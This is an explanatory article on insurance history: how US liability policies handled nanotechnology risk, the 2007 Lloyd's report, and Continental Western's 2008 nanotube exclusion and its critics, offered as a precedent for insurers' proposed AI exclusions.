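# The 2008 nanotechnology insurance exclusion as a precedent for AI exclusions

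## How liability policies treat a new technology, and what Lloyd's advised in 2007

In 2008 Continental Western, a US insurer of businesses, announced that its policies would no longer cover injury or damage from nanotubes or nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Carbon nanotubes, hollow cylinders of carbon atoms a few nanometres wide, are among its best-known products. In 2025 several large insurers asked US regulators to let them exclude liabilities arising from artificial intelligence. Whether the nanotechnology exclusion is a useful precedent for AI depends partly on what an exclusion does in a liability policy, and partly on what insurers knew about nanotechnology at the time. In December 2007, nine months before Continental Western's announcement, the insurance market Lloyd's of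 London had summarised that knowledge.

### Broad cover, narrowed by exclusions

Liability insurance pays for a policyholder's legal defence and for damages owed to others. The standard US version for businesses is the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, which covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as libel. PropertyCasualty360's *CGL Coverage Form Coverage A Bodily Injury and Property Damage Liability* (2008) describes the policy's main part as a broad insuring agreement followed by exclusions that define its scope. An exclusion removes a stated kind of loss that the policy would otherwise cover.

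The insuring agreement covers bodily injury or property damage that happens during the policy period and is caused by an accident, which the policy calls an "occurrence". It does not list approved technologies. A manufacturer that starts adding carbon nanotubes to its tennis rackets halfway through the year therefore keeps the same cover, even if neither the manufacturer nor the insurer has considered nanotubes. Insurers call cover "silent" when it exists only because the policy neither names nor excludes the risk. Affirmative cover names the risk and states the terms on which the insurer accepts it.

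Insurers first covered nanotechnology under existing policies that did not mention it. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, said in its 2004 report *Nanotechnology* that such products were already "generally covered by existing treaties" (standing reinsurance contracts). *Small sizes that matter*, a 2005 report by the German insurer Allianz in co-operation with the OECD, described this "innocent" acceptance of risk as typical of the early phase of many new technologies.

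To address a new technology explicitly, an insurer usually attaches an endorsement, a form that changes the policy's terms, rather than rewriting the whole policy. Most new exclusions are added this way. US insurers usually take the core CGL form from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a writer of standard forms that is now part of the data company Verisk. AmGUARD Insurance Company's *Common Policy Declarations* (2024) describe an ordinary one-year policy for neighbourhood associations in Kirkland, Washington, with a premium of $4,153. The policy consists of the ISO form and a long schedule of endorsements, more than a dozen of which are exclusions, including separate ones for asbestos, lead, radioactive matter, fungus and pollution.

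Counting such exclusions across the market is hard. In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and an insurer admitted to a state's market must generally file its policy forms with the regulator, in many cases for approval before use. A filing shows that an insurer may use a form, but not how many policies carry it. Surplus lines insurers, which cover risks that are hard to place elsewhere, leave even less of a record. According to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), states generally do not regulate these insurers' policy forms, so an exclusion can become common among them without appearing in any public filing. NAIC's *Surplus Lines* (2025) includes Lloyd's syndicates, the groups that underwrite risks at Lloyd's, in this part of the market.

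### Asbestos, and the question of which year pays

Asbestos shaped most of what insurers wrote about nanotechnology. It is the standard example of a latent claim, in which harm appears years after the exposure that caused it. Swiss Re's 2004 report reprinted a chronology that runs from a British factory inspector's warning about asbestos dust in 1898 to the French and EU bans in 1998–99. In the meantime, insurers sold liability policies for decades without accounting for asbestos disease in the price. Their losses are still growing. AM Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurers, estimates in its December 2025 report *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* that the industry's net asbestos losses will eventually reach $100 billion. Insurers booked $1.5 billion of that in 2024, 37.3% more than in 2023.

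When an old exposure leads to a claim today, the policy's trigger is the event that decides which year's policy has to pay. Under an occurrence trigger, the policy in force when the injury happened pays, however late the claim arrives. The standard wording, reproduced in Insurance Journal (2016), requires that the injury "occurs during the policy period". IRMI's *Coverage Challenges in CGL Insuring Agreements* warns that this is commonly misread as referring to the date of the accident that caused the injury, rather than the date of the injury itself. Under a claims-made trigger, the policy in force when the claim arrives pays.

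Suppose a worker at a factory that buys carbon nanotubes breathes in nanotube dust from 2008 to 2012, falls ill in 2030 and sues the nanotube supplier that year. The claim is against the supplier because CGL policies don't cover injuries to an employer's own staff, which fall under workers' compensation insurance. Each year, the supplier bought a policy with a $1 million limit.

If those policies have occurrence triggers, and a court finds that each year of exposure did some injury, all five policies from 2008 to 2012 may have to pay, up to a total of $5 million. Gradual injury can qualify because the 1973 standard form already included "continuous and repeated exposure" in its definition of an occurrence (PropertyCasualty360, *History of the CGL Policy*, 2017). The clause that Argo Group's *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020) labels the "Montrose Provision" would give the insurers little help,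 since it bars cover for injury that the policyholder knew about before the policy began, and in 2012 nobody knew. If the court also counted the years after 2012 when the disease had no symptoms, later policies could have to pay too. IRMI notes that under the standard ISO form, defence costs are paid in addition to the limit and have no dollar cap of their own.

With claims-made terms throughout, only the 2030 policy applies, and it pays at most $1 million in damages. If the court awards $3 million, the supplier must pay the other $2 million itself. The insurer may benefit even more from having two decades of toxicology research by 2030, because it can use that research to raise its price or exclude nanotubes before the claim is made. If it excludes them, the supplier has no cover for the claim, despite having paid premiums from 2008 to 2012.

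An aggregate limit caps what an insurer will pay for all claims in one policy period, however many people are harmed. If forty workers fall ill with damages of $1 million each, and a court treats each illness as a separate occurrence, one occurrence policy with no aggregate limit could cost its insurer $40 million. With a $2 million aggregate limit, the same policy would cost $2 million, though five years of such policies would still add up to $10 million.

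Reinsurers called this adding-up the "stacking of limits", and Swiss Re proposed claims-made cover as a remedy in 2004. Allianz cited another reinsurer, Gen Re, as saying that insurers were writing most nanotechnology risks on occurrence policies, which are exposed to stacking.

### The Lloyd's report of December 2007

Lloyd's is a marketplace in which separate syndicates insure risks, so a report from its central organisation advises underwriters but does not bind them. Its Emerging Risks team looks for issues that may be significant but that insurers do not yet fully understand or allow for in terms, prices, reserves or capital. Lloyd's published *Nanotechnology* (2007) to tell its own market and the wider industry what was known, so that insurers could decide on what terms to offer cover. The team presented the report at a seminar at Lloyd's that December.

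The Lloyd's report reviewed existing work, including a 2004 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and published toxicology and commercial market research. Geoffrey Hunt of the University of Surrey and Richard Owen of the Environment Agency contributed advice. The Lloyd's report contains no claims data, and probably none existed. Insurance Journal's *Nanotechnology presents great opportunity, but the impact on insurance is still unknown*, from March 2008, quotes the head of claims at a large broker, who knew of no nanotechnology claims.

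The market figures are rough estimates from the time. Products containing nanotechnology were worth between $30 billion and $200 billion in 2005, and one research firm, Lux Research, expected them to make up 15% of all products by value by 2014. Lloyd's cautioned that the nanotechnology is typically only a fraction of such a product's value. A public inventory listed 580 consumer products in October 2007, 175% more than in March 2006. Of these, 61% were in the health and fitness category, which included clothing, cosmetics and sports equipment.

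The team followed the Royal Society, which saw the danger in free particles and nanotubes, not in those embedded in a solid product. This is partly because chemical reactions take place at surfaces, and small particles have a large surface area for their volume. A cube with sides of 1 centimetre has a surface of 6 square centimetres, but the same material cut into cubes with sides of 1 nanometre has a surface of 60 million square centimetres. Free particles also disperse easily in air and water, and manufacturers could make them cheaply and in bulk.

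Carbon nanotubes worried the team most because they are strong and can resemble asbestos fibres in shape. Asbestos fibres cause damage by lodging deep in the lung. Immune cells try to digest them, fail and die, which draws in more immune cells, while scar tissue builds up. One study that Lloyd's cited found that nanotubes also caused inflammation and scarring. Other studies found no ill effect, and work on long-term exposure had barely started. Lloyd's wrote that "we simply do not know" whether nanoparticles could cause chronic disease like asbestosis.

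A lawyer who reviewed the report for Technology Law Source in the week it came out thought it well worth reading but found two gaps. Lloyd's had said little about how often people are exposed to free particles, and it had overlooked a fair amount of research contradicting its claim that nanomaterials readily penetrate the skin. The first gap matters more to an insurer because a hazardous particle that hardly anyone inhales produces few claims.

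The team then offered five scenarios for large losses:

- a pollution spill from a plant that makes nanoparticles;
- chronic illness among the workers who make them;
- particles that leach out of products and build up in the environment;
- a product recall after research shows a hazard;
- claims against a company and its directors for selling a product that research had indicated to be unsafe.

Lloyd's called these "purely speculative" and gave no probabilities, though it did think them plausible, if extreme.

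Lloyd's advised in 2007 that insurers would be prudent to consider adverse scenarios when setting terms, prices and capital. In particular, it said they should consider whether a claims-made trigger was more appropriate than an occurrence trigger, and whether limits should have an aggregate cap. For environmental damage, it suggested they might also consider excluding losses from falling property values.

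That last item is the only exclusion the report proposed, and it applies to a type of loss rather than a technology. Lloyd's did not call for excluding nanotechnology as a whole. The report's conclusions welcomed this kind of innovation and expected insurers to keep covering the resulting products. Trevor Maynard of the Emerging Risks team later took a similar position in *Nanotechnologies* (2011), a set of slides giving his personal views. He listed ten ways for an insurer to manage an emerging technology, including excluding the risk outright and excluding it but then writing back a limited amount of cover.

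### Why Lloyd's wanted a definition first

The report's chapter on regulation did discuss a general exclusion, mostly explaining why one would be hard to write. With little regulation and no agreed definition of a nanotechnology product, an insurer that wants to avoid covering large latent losses has to draft an exclusion wide enough to fit whatever definition emerges later. In a mass tort, where large numbers of people claim injury from the same product, a court may still rule that the claims fall outside such an exclusion. A regulated and well-defined product would allow tighter wording that third parties would be less likely to contest. Lloyd's concluded that the industry should lobby for clarity.

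Lloyd's cited no case in support, but the legal risk is real because US courts generally read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. The report also shows that the term was loosely defined. Some scientists put the upper limit of a nanoparticle at 100 nanometres, others at 300 or even 1,000. Its table of nano-sized objects includes viruses, particles from burning petrol and diesel, and volcanic ash. Adding a few molecules to an insoluble carbon nanotube can make it dissolve in water and behave quite differently in the body, but both versions have the same name. An exclusion for everything at this scale would apply to car exhaust, and if the forecast of 15% of all products had come true, it would have left many ordinary manufacturers with a gap in their cover.

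All of this is from the insurer's point of view. A clear definition helps an insurer exclude a risk as much as it helps to price one, and a manufacturer seeking cover benefits only when the insurer uses the definition for pricing.

Insurers had noted earlier that nanotechnology was hard to define. In its 2004 comparison of nanotechnology with asbestos, Swiss Re marked asbestos as a defined substance, but not nanotechnology. Allianz argued in 2005 that a general exclusion was "neither feasible nor appropriate", partly because there was no uniform set of definitions and partly because the risks varied so much between applications. It did not rule out excluding particular uses, such as injecting nanoparticles into contaminated land. Nearly every speaker at a 2006 conference that Swiss Re hosted with the International Risk Governance Council stressed the need for a standard nomenclature, according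 to Swiss Re's *The Risk Governance of Nanotechnology* (2006).

Until regulation arrived, Lloyd's advised insurers to look for evidence that the projects they covered followed the Nano Risk Framework, a voluntary procedure for assessing a new nanomaterial over its whole life. The Lloyd's report wrongly attributes the framework to the OECD in its summary and regulation chapter, but its case study correctly attributes it to the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense, which published the 104-page document in June 2007. Claims Journal had already passed on a Lloyd's reading list with the same error in November, before the report came out. The error is small, but an underwriter might well give more weight to a standard from an intergovernmental body than to one that a manufacturer had helped to write.

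In March 2008, Insurance Journal reported no known nanotechnology exclusions in US general liability, workers' compensation, environmental or professional liability policies. It used the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter's three-stage account of how insurers treat a new risk. In the first stage, existing policies continue to cover the risk while insurers study it. In the second, insurers become fearful and respond with lower limits, claims-made terms and exclusions. In the third, they know enough to sell cover designed for the risk at a reasonable price. The magazine placed nanotechnology in the first stage.

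## Continental Western's 2008 exclusion: its wording, reasons and critics

Continental Western Insurance Group of Des Moines, Iowa, wrote a nanotechnology exclusion six months after Insurance Journal reported that there were no known ones in US general liability policies. In September 2008 the group posted three documents on its website: the exclusion, a notice to policyholders about it, and a paper called "Background on Nanotubes" that gave the group's reasons. Technology Law Source, a blog of the law firm Porter Wright, published copies before the group took them down. The insurance law blog Insure Reinsure identifies the form as CW 33 69, "Nanotubes and Nanotechnology Exclusion".

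The exact day of the announcement is uncertain, but it was no later than 19 September, when Richard Denison quoted the company's statement in *Giving new meaning to the phrase "Insuring the safety of nanomaterials"*. The journal *Environmental Science & Technology* gave the statement a later date, 24 September, in an article that Jim excerpted in *Insurance industry looking for more data on nanotechnology risks*, a post for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit.

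### Four insurers and six kinds of policy

The exclusion applied to four insurers owned by W. R. Berkley Corporation, one of the largest insurers of US businesses: Continental Western Insurance Company, Union Insurance Company, Acadia Insurance Company and Firemen's Insurance Company of Washington, D.C. According to W. R. Berkley's 2008 annual report, they were among the six companies that wrote its regional business, which served small and mid-sized firms and public bodies. In 2007, according to W. R. Berkley's *Form 10-K*, Continental Western operated in 18 states in the Midwest and Pacific Northwest, and Acadia in 8 in the Northeast. Few of their customers are likely to have made nanotubes, though many probably sold or used products containing nanotechnology.

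The group planned to attach the form to general liability, umbrella, business owners, business auto, motor carrier and garage policies. An umbrella policy pays once the limits of the policies beneath it run out, and a business owners policy is a package for small firms. Business auto policies are for company vehicles, motor carrier policies are for truckers, and garage policies are for car dealers and repair shops.

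The form was to apply only to policies taking effect on or after 15 November 2008, so it could not undo cover that the group had already sold. In the earlier example, the nanotube supplier's five one-year occurrence policies from 2008 to 2012 might together pay $5 million. If each policy began on 1 January, the exclusion would remove nanotube cover from all but the 2008 policy, cutting the total to $1 million.

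### What the form removed

The form excluded all three kinds of loss that a CGL policy covers (injury to people, damage to property, and personal and advertising injury) where the loss was "related to the exposure of nanotubes and nanotechnology in any form". Excluding the first two makes sense for a substance that the insurer feared might be a new asbestos. Excluding personal and advertising injury is harder to explain, because it covers claims such as libel, which exposure to a particle cannot cause. A cosmetics firm sued over an advertisement that disparaged a rival's nanoparticles might have had no cover.

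A long list of circumstances followed, of which *Insurance Company Will Exclude Nanotubes And Nanotechnology From Coverage* (Bergeson, 2008) quotes sixteen from the notice to policyholders. Four are ways into the body: consumption, ingestion, inhalation and absorption. Six describe a substance getting loose: discharge, dispersal, seepage, migration, release and escape. The rest are use, contact, exposure, proliferation, presence and existence. Technology Law Source's quotations leave out the four ways into the body, but "exposure to" would probably cover them.

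The exclusion's terms discharge, dispersal, seepage, migration, release and escape appear in the same order in the pollution exclusion of the standard commercial general liability (CGL) policy. They suit pollutants, which are physical substances that can leak out of a tank. Nanotechnology is a way of making things, so it is hard to say what its "seepage" or "existence" would be.

The form also excluded "any losses arising from lawsuits" related to nanotubes or nanotechnology. *One Insurer Excludes Nanotechnology from Policies* (Jim, 2008) reprints a newsletter in which the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, described the exclusion as extending to "actual, alleged, or threatened" presence or exposure. An insurer's duty to defend a policyholder usually depends on what the plaintiff alleges, whether or not it is true. Under this wording, a manufacturer wrongly accused of using nanotubes might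 have to pay its own lawyers to prove it hadn't.

### Testing the definitions

The exclusion's scope depended on two definitions. The form defined nanotechnology as "engineering at a molecular or atomic level" and set no size limit in nanometres. It defined nanotubes as "hollow cylinders of carbon atoms or carbon fibers", or any form of nanotechnology with "remarkable strength and electrical properties". It gave no test for "remarkable" and did not distinguish free particles from those embedded in a solid product, although the Royal Society had seen the danger in free particles.

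Technology Law Source applied the exclusion's definition of nanotubes to a carbon-fibre fishing rod. The rod is a hollow cylinder of carbon fibres, so it meets the definition even if its maker has never used a nanoscale material. If the rod snaps and injures an angler, the insurer could refuse the claim.

By 2008 chipmakers were building transistors with layers only a few atoms thick. A computer chip is not a hollow cylinder, but this work is hard to describe as anything but engineering at an atomic level. Read literally, the exclusion would then apply to a house fire started by a faulty chip in a heater. Since the group also meant to attach the form to vehicle policies, it might even apply to a crash caused by a car's electronics. The wording allows this reading, though a court would probably not go that far.

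The definition's strangest result is that it arguably fits an ordinary sunscreen without nanoparticles better than a transparent one that contains them. Transparent sunscreens, which were among the best-known nanotechnology products on sale, contain mineral particles too small to see on the skin. Their makers could argue that producing a finer mineral powder is not engineering at a molecular level. The active ingredient in the ordinary sunscreen, however, is a molecule that chemists designed to absorb ultraviolet light.

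The form could therefore exclude products that nobody was worried about while leaving room for dispute over the products that did cause concern. As Lloyd's had warned, a court might not enforce an exclusion this broad. Technology Law Source suspected that the group had meant to exclude nanoscale materials, and considered even that far too broad because many such materials had no known hazard.

### The company's reasons

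Continental Western said it wanted to remove cover for the "unknown and unknowable risks" of products and processes involving nanotubes. It cited reports that workers might be inhaling carbon nanotubes, which look like asbestos fibres, and called what had happened to companies involved with asbestos "a very similar issue". It also cited the public inventory of consumer products kept by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research project. The inventory gave some idea of how many policyholders might be selling nanotechnology, but not of how many people were breathing in nanotubes.

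The exclusion did not match the fear of inhaled nanotubes very well. The workers most likely to inhale nanotubes were those who made them, but the exclusion did not apply to workers' compensation policies. It would have mattered more for claims by consumers, or by a customer's workers against a supplier.

An insurer that excludes a risk because too little is known about it collects no claims data on it, and so cannot use its own experience to price cover later. David Baxter, a researcher on emerging risks at Lloyd's, made this point in a presentation summarised in *Insurance, Nanotechnology, and Risk* (Monica, 2009). But an insurer of small businesses may reasonably prefer to let other insurers pay the claims that produce the data.

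In its original announcement, the company presented the exclusion as narrow. It said that excluding injury and damage "specifically caused by nanotubes and nanotechnology" allowed it to keep covering the many companies that used nanotechnology for their other risks. That is a fair argument for a narrow exclusion, but the form was wider than the company's description of it. Suppose a nanotube-reinforced tennis racket has a badly glued grip, flies out of a player's hand and hits a spectator. The announcement implies that the maker is covered, because the nanotubes did not cause the injury. But the form excluded "any manufacturing processes or products" that included nanotubes.

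### The two mouse studies

Two studies published in 2008 prompted the alarm. In both, researchers injected multi-walled carbon nanotubes, which consist of several tubes nested inside one another, into the abdomens of mice. The abdomen has a lining similar to the one around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. Injection puts fibres directly onto the abdominal lining, so it can show whether they do harm once they arrive, but not whether inhaled fibres would reach the lining around the lungs.

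Poland and colleagues published their study in *Nature Nanotechnology* in May. Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009), in *Mesothelioma*, describe its design. The team tested four nanotube samples, along with short and long asbestos. Each mouse received 50 micrograms of material, and the team looked for inflammation after one and seven days. One nanotube sample was short, at 1 to 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and one was tangled, at 5 to 20. In the two long samples, 24% and 84% of the fibres exceeded 15 micrometres.

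Only the long nanotubes and the long asbestos, not the short or tangled nanotubes, caused inflammation and granulomas (clumps of immune cells that form around material the body cannot remove). The experiment was much too brief to show whether any of the mice would develop cancer.

The other study did find cancer. Takagi, Hirose and colleagues (2008), in *Induction of mesothelioma in p53+/− mouse by intraperitoneal application*, used mice with only one working copy of p53, a tumour-suppressing gene. They gave each mouse a single 3-milligram injection, sixty times Poland's dose, and followed the animals for 25 weeks. Of the nanotube particles, 27.5% were longer than 5 micrometres. Mesothelioma appeared in 14 of 16 mice given nanotubes and in 14 of 18 given the same weight of blue asbestos, which contained roughly ten times as many fibres. None appeared in mice given fullerenes (carbon molecules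 often shaped like a ball) or only the carrier liquid.

Other scientists objected to the high dose and the use of cancer-prone mice. The team replied that this breed does not develop mesothelioma unusually often by itself. *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* (Takagi, Hirose and colleagues, 2012), the team's later work, again found tumours, this time at much lower doses. Even in 2008, Takagi and colleagues did not think their result settled how dangerous nanotubes are to people. Glass fibres can have the same size and shape as asbestos, yet they seem less likely to cause mesothelioma because the body clears them faster. The team wanted researchers to test how long nanotubes last in the body before governments regulated them.

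The law firm Vorys (2008) wrongly told its clients that the studies had found that "inhaled carbon nanotubes are capable of producing mesothelioma". No mouse in either study inhaled nanotubes, and only Takagi's team found mesothelioma. In a review of the Takagi paper, the toxicologist Annette Santamaria stressed the difference between its method and inhalation. Jaurand and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put nanotubes into rats' windpipes. Immune cells and the lymphatic system cleared nanotubes from the lungs, and after six months the researchers found no evidence that any had crossed the pulmonary barrier. Continental Western had been more careful than Vorys, saying only that nanotubes' appearance raised a concern and that long-term effects needed more analysis.

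The studies gave an insurer good reason to worry about long, stiff nanotubes that people might inhale, much less reason to exclude short or tangled ones, and no reason to exclude computer chips. An exclusion limited to long fibres would have fit the evidence much better, though it would have been difficult to apply because a single batch contains many lengths and the policyholder may not know the mix.

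### Reactions in 2008

The NanoBusiness Alliance said the decision "was not well thought out". It mainly argued that a technology has no risks of its own and only the products made with it do. It also complained that the definitions could apply to almost any business, and hoped the insurer would reconsider or withdraw the exclusion. The Alliance represented companies that stood to lose cover, but the fishing rod and the chip support its complaint about the definitions.

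Denison, a senior scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, was more welcoming. He saw the exclusion as an early warning from the insurance industry, like Swiss Re's 2004 report, and as evidence that poor data on nanomaterials had consequences for business. He suggested that if other insurers followed, campaigners might find it easier to win federal money for safety research. Denison did not discuss the definitions, and his argument doesn't depend on them, because even a badly drafted exclusion can show that an insurer is worried.

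James McCleary, W. R. Berkley's senior vice president for underwriting, wrote about the subject in PropertyCasualty360 in March 2009. He too compared nanotubes with asbestos, and he correctly reported that Poland's team in Edinburgh had used injections. But he advised underwriters to learn which nanomaterials might do long-term harm and which were considered benign. He did not mention his own group's form, which had not made that distinction.

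### What became of the form

Continental Western's documents disappeared from its website on the day the news publisher BNA reported on them, according to Technology Law Source. The group may have been withdrawing the exclusion, or it may only have wanted less attention. Monica, a Porter Wright lawyer, noted in October 2009 that it had been "quickly removed", which could refer to the exclusion or to the web pages.

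Vorys, however, told clients on 16 December 2008 that the group's policies had excluded nanotechnology since 15 November. Its alert quotes the September announcement but cites no policy issued with the form attached, so it is weak evidence that the group introduced the exclusion.

State filings would be better evidence. These were mostly standard policies, so an exclusion used across the group should have left a record in several states. A web search for the form's number and title finds no such filing and no later policy containing the form. The states' own filing databases may still hold a record, and it is unknown whether any policyholder ever received CW 33 69.

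## How far nanotechnology exclusions spread, and what became of the feared claims

Few insurers seem to have copied Continental Western. In March 2009, six months after the announcement, Rhitu Chatterjee wrote in *Environmental Science & Technology* that fears of similar decisions by other insurers were "as yet unrealized", in a passage that Jim excerpted. *Insurers Scrutinize Nanotechnology* (2009), a post on the blog Technology Law Source, summarised the same article differently, saying that "some companies" had decided to exclude nanomaterials. The post named none, and the phrase may refer to the group's four insurers. Six months was also too soon to tell whether others would follow, because most business policies renew only once a year.

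### Conflicting accounts of the spread

Most later accounts agree with Chatterjee. *Emerging Issues* (Kingdollar, 2013), a set of slides from the reinsurer Gen Re, lists "No Specific Nano Exclusions or Terms" for general liability and umbrella policies. Law360's *Evolving Insurance Coverage For Nanotechnology Risks* (2016), by two lawyers at Covington & Burling, mentions one insurer's reported exclusion in 2008 and adds that the practice "has not become widespread". The KBS Research Bulletin (2018), from the University of Limerick's business school, mentions "one attempt to exclude nanotechnology".

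StrategicRisk, a magazine for corporate risk managers, reported by contrast that many insurers excluded nanotechnology in their fine print. The article is undated but probably from about 2015, because it includes a forecast that nanotechnology products would be worth €2 trillion "this year", and Meili, a consultant to insurers, cited a forecast of up to $3 trillion for 2015. The only exclusion wording it quotes is Continental Western's, which it attributes to "a certain US company", and it names no other insurer with an exclusion. It also quotes an underwriter at AIG. AIG's subsidiary Lexington sold nanotechnology cover, so AIG stood to gain if readers believed that its rivals refused the risk.

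The other sources had interests too. Gen Re could see many insurers' wordings, which probably gave it the best view. But Kingdollar was warning insurers about a risk they already carried, and the line on the slide may describe only the standard forms. Covington represents policyholders, so it sees large companies' policies, but it also benefits if courts accept that ordinary policies cover nanotechnology. The Limerick authors included Trevor Maynard of Lloyd's and a broker at Lockton. They argued for more contact between scientists and insurers, on the grounds that exclusions might come later.

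None of these sources had counted policies. StrategicRisk could still be partly right about surplus lines insurers, whose forms often leave no public record. An insurer could also write "carbon nanotubes" on ISO's designated products exclusion, a standard form on which the underwriter names the excluded product. That would remove cover for one customer without creating a form with nanotechnology in its title. But a single clause from 2008 is not enough evidence for a claim about "many insurers".

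### Two reinsurance clauses

Some nanotechnology exclusions did exist in reinsurance. The EU-funded report *Draft guidelines regarding the correct implementation of risk transfer in insurance models* (Murphy, Mullins and colleagues, 2021) includes two anonymised clauses, with comments from an unnamed reinsurance professional. The first excludes all liability arising from products or manufacturing processes "involving Nanotechnology". The second starts the same way but exempts policies that are claims-made, count defence costs towards the limit and exclude occupational disease.

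When a reinsurer excludes nanotechnology, the insurer still has to pay a manufacturer's claim but cannot recover any of the money from the reinsurer. The insurer therefore has a reason to exclude nanotechnology from its own policies, or to sell cover on terms the reinsurer accepts. The second clause encourages insurers to sell cover on those terms, and the reinsurance professional recommended that clause because it limits both latent claims and defence costs.

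Another of its exceptions is badly drafted. Read literally, it exempts policies that cover a fall in property values without visible damage, but the professional thought the clause excluded such losses.

Both clauses use a 2007 definition from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. It requires work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, novel properties that result from the small size, and an ability to control matter at the atomic scale. This definition is narrower than Continental Western's. The carbon-fibre fishing rod would probably fall outside it, because the rod's fibres are thousands of nanometres thick, but a modern computer chip might meet it. Neither clause distinguishes free particles from those embedded in a solid product.

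The two examples show that people in the reinsurance business drafted such exclusions and thought them worth recommending, but they do not show how many contracts, if any, contained them. Murphy and colleagues described insurers as "more relaxed" about nanotechnology by 2021.

### What most insurers did instead

Most insurers left nanotechnology in their existing policies, partly because of competition. An insurer that refuses to cover one activity of a large client may lose the whole account, and Murphy and colleagues thought this tempted insurers to leave poorly understood risks under general liability cover until claims or near misses appeared. Finley, an underwriter at Munich Re's American business, gave another reason in the slide deck *Emerging Issues* (2018). Nanotechnology is a process used in thousands of products, so a workable exclusion would have to name a particular product or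 material.

In a November 2010 position paper, the Chief Risk Officers Forum, a group of European insurers' risk managers, warned that insurers were taking on nanotechnology risks every day, "knowingly or unknowingly", as quoted in NANOTEC's *Insuring the Unknown*. Meili reported the paper in 2013 and wrote that excluding nanotechnology was "no option", given its economic potential. It is unclear how much of that was the Forum's view and how much was Meili's own.

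The Forum's paper, as Finley reproduced it, sorted products into five groups:

- free nanoparticles and nanotubes, and active products;
- food and drugs;
- products that can release particles when people use or dispose of them;
- products with particles fixed inside;
- conventional products and materials.

An underwriter could use these groups to charge a maker of nanotube powder more than a maker of tennis rackets, whereas Continental Western's form treated the two alike.

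Some insurers studied their customers more closely. National Law Review's *Insuring Nanotech Risk*, a 2010 article by a broker at Willis, describes Zurich's software for rating a particle's hazard by features such as size, shape and solubility. ACE assessed nanotechnology risks case by case. But in 2016, Covington's lawyers thought a typical insurer might not ask whether a product contained nanomaterials unless the customer's main business was making nanomaterials.

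ISO tried to collect data by introducing two classifications from 1 September 2011, one for manufacturers of nanomaterials and one for distributors, according to *The Insurance Services Office ("ISO") Has Announced New General Liability Classifications* (2011), by the law firm Day Pitney. Insurers use such codes to group similar businesses so that ISO can compare their losses. Day Pitney expected standard policy wording to follow. As of 2018, according to Finley, ISO had no nanotechnology exclusion and no plans to write one, though it later wrote exclusions for generative AI.

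The classifications could capture only part of the risk. They apply to businesses that make or sell nanomaterials for others, so a claim against a sunscreen maker would normally appear under cosmetics. The body that classifies US workers' compensation risks also had no separate code for nanotechnology, although workers who handle loose powder are among the people most likely to inhale it.

ISO thought its pollution and designated products exclusions were enough. But it is doubtful whether the pollution exclusion would apply to nanoparticles. Fischette and Gallozzi (2010), in *Insurers' Response to Nanotech Suits*, found that some US courts apply the exclusion only to traditional environmental pollution, while others apply it to almost any harmful substance. An Iowa court had refused to treat sand used in a manufacturing process as a pollutant. By that reasoning, nanotubes that a factory mixes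 into plastic might not be pollutants either. As of 2018, no court had tested the question in a nanotechnology case.

Insurers could also argue that nobody had suffered an injury. Fischette and Gallozzi, the two Covington lawyers, imagined a patient who is not ill but sues because nanomaterials have escaped from the coating of an artificial knee. In similar cases, some courts had held that exposure to HIV-contaminated blood without symptoms was not bodily injury, while others had required insurers to pay for medical monitoring after exposure to a dangerous substance.

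### LexNanoShield

On 30 March 2010 Lexington launched LexNanoShield, a policy for US firms that made nanomaterials or used them in their processes. Technology Law Source's *First Nanospecific Insurance Lexington Insurance Company Introduces LexNanoShield* (2010) described it as probably the first liability cover in the country designed for nanotechnology. The policy combined general and product liability with cover for recalls and for pollution by the firm's products. According to Insurance Journal, buyers also received two hours with a law firm, two hours of technical consulting and on-site safety advice. Lexington aimed the policy at smaller firms that lacked expertise in managing risk.

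According to Covington's article in Law360, the cover for bodily injury, apart from pollution, was much the same as in any general liability policy at the time, except that it was claims-made. A firm that switched from an occurrence policy might therefore get less protection against latent claims.

Defence costs counted towards the limit. If a nanotube supplier had a $1 million limit and spent $400,000 on lawyers, only $600,000 would remain for damages. The standard CGL policy would pay the legal costs on top of the $1 million limit.

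Recall cover had two parts, each with an aggregate limit of $100,000. One was for the firm's own expenses, and the other was for certain payments it owed to distributors, buyers or users. The cover did not apply to medical implants, hormone treatments, or products that people eat or put on their skin unless these were "generally recognized as safe", a US regulatory term. That could leave a maker of nanoparticle sunscreen without cover. Almost all disputes went to binding arbitration, so a policyholder could not normally ask a court to interpret the policy.

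The Covington lawyers also thought that LexNanoShield gave very limited cover for property damage caused by a firm's products. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the exclusion they quote, for damage to "your product arising out of it or any part of it", uses the same words as the standard CGL form. In that form, it excludes damage to the policyholder's own product but not damage that the product does to other property.

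The lawyers suggested that a company with substantial resources might do better to rely on its existing policy. That policy did not mention nanotechnology, courts generally read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, and the policy usually had an occurrence trigger. The company might have to sue to get paid, and Covington stood to gain business from such lawsuits, but the advice makes sense for a company that can afford one. A small nanotube maker might reasonably prefer LexNanoShield, which expressly covered pollution by the insured's products, to a long argument over whether a nanotube is a pollutant.

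The latest clear evidence that LexNanoShield was on sale is the 2016 article, which described it as the only nanotechnology policy on the market. Murphy and colleagues found "very few" specialised products in 2021 but named none, so it is uncertain whether Lexington still offers LexNanoShield.

Covington's lawyers wrote that insurers generally respond to new liabilities by first resisting claims under policies that do not exclude the risk, then adding exclusions, and finally selling new cover for an additional premium. Insurers have not followed this pattern closely with nanotechnology. Continental Western announced its exclusion before anyone had made a known claim, and Lexington launched its product less than two years later, without waiting for exclusions to spread.

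### The claims record

The lawsuits that insurers feared have been slow to arrive. PropertyCasualty360's *Nanotechnology and Insurance* (2013) found no cases about the side effects of exposure, only disputes over matters such as trade secrets. In 2018 Finley called litigation "minimal" and listed two suits, both by campaign groups against US regulators. Neither sought damages from a manufacturer, so a liability insurer would have had nothing to pay.

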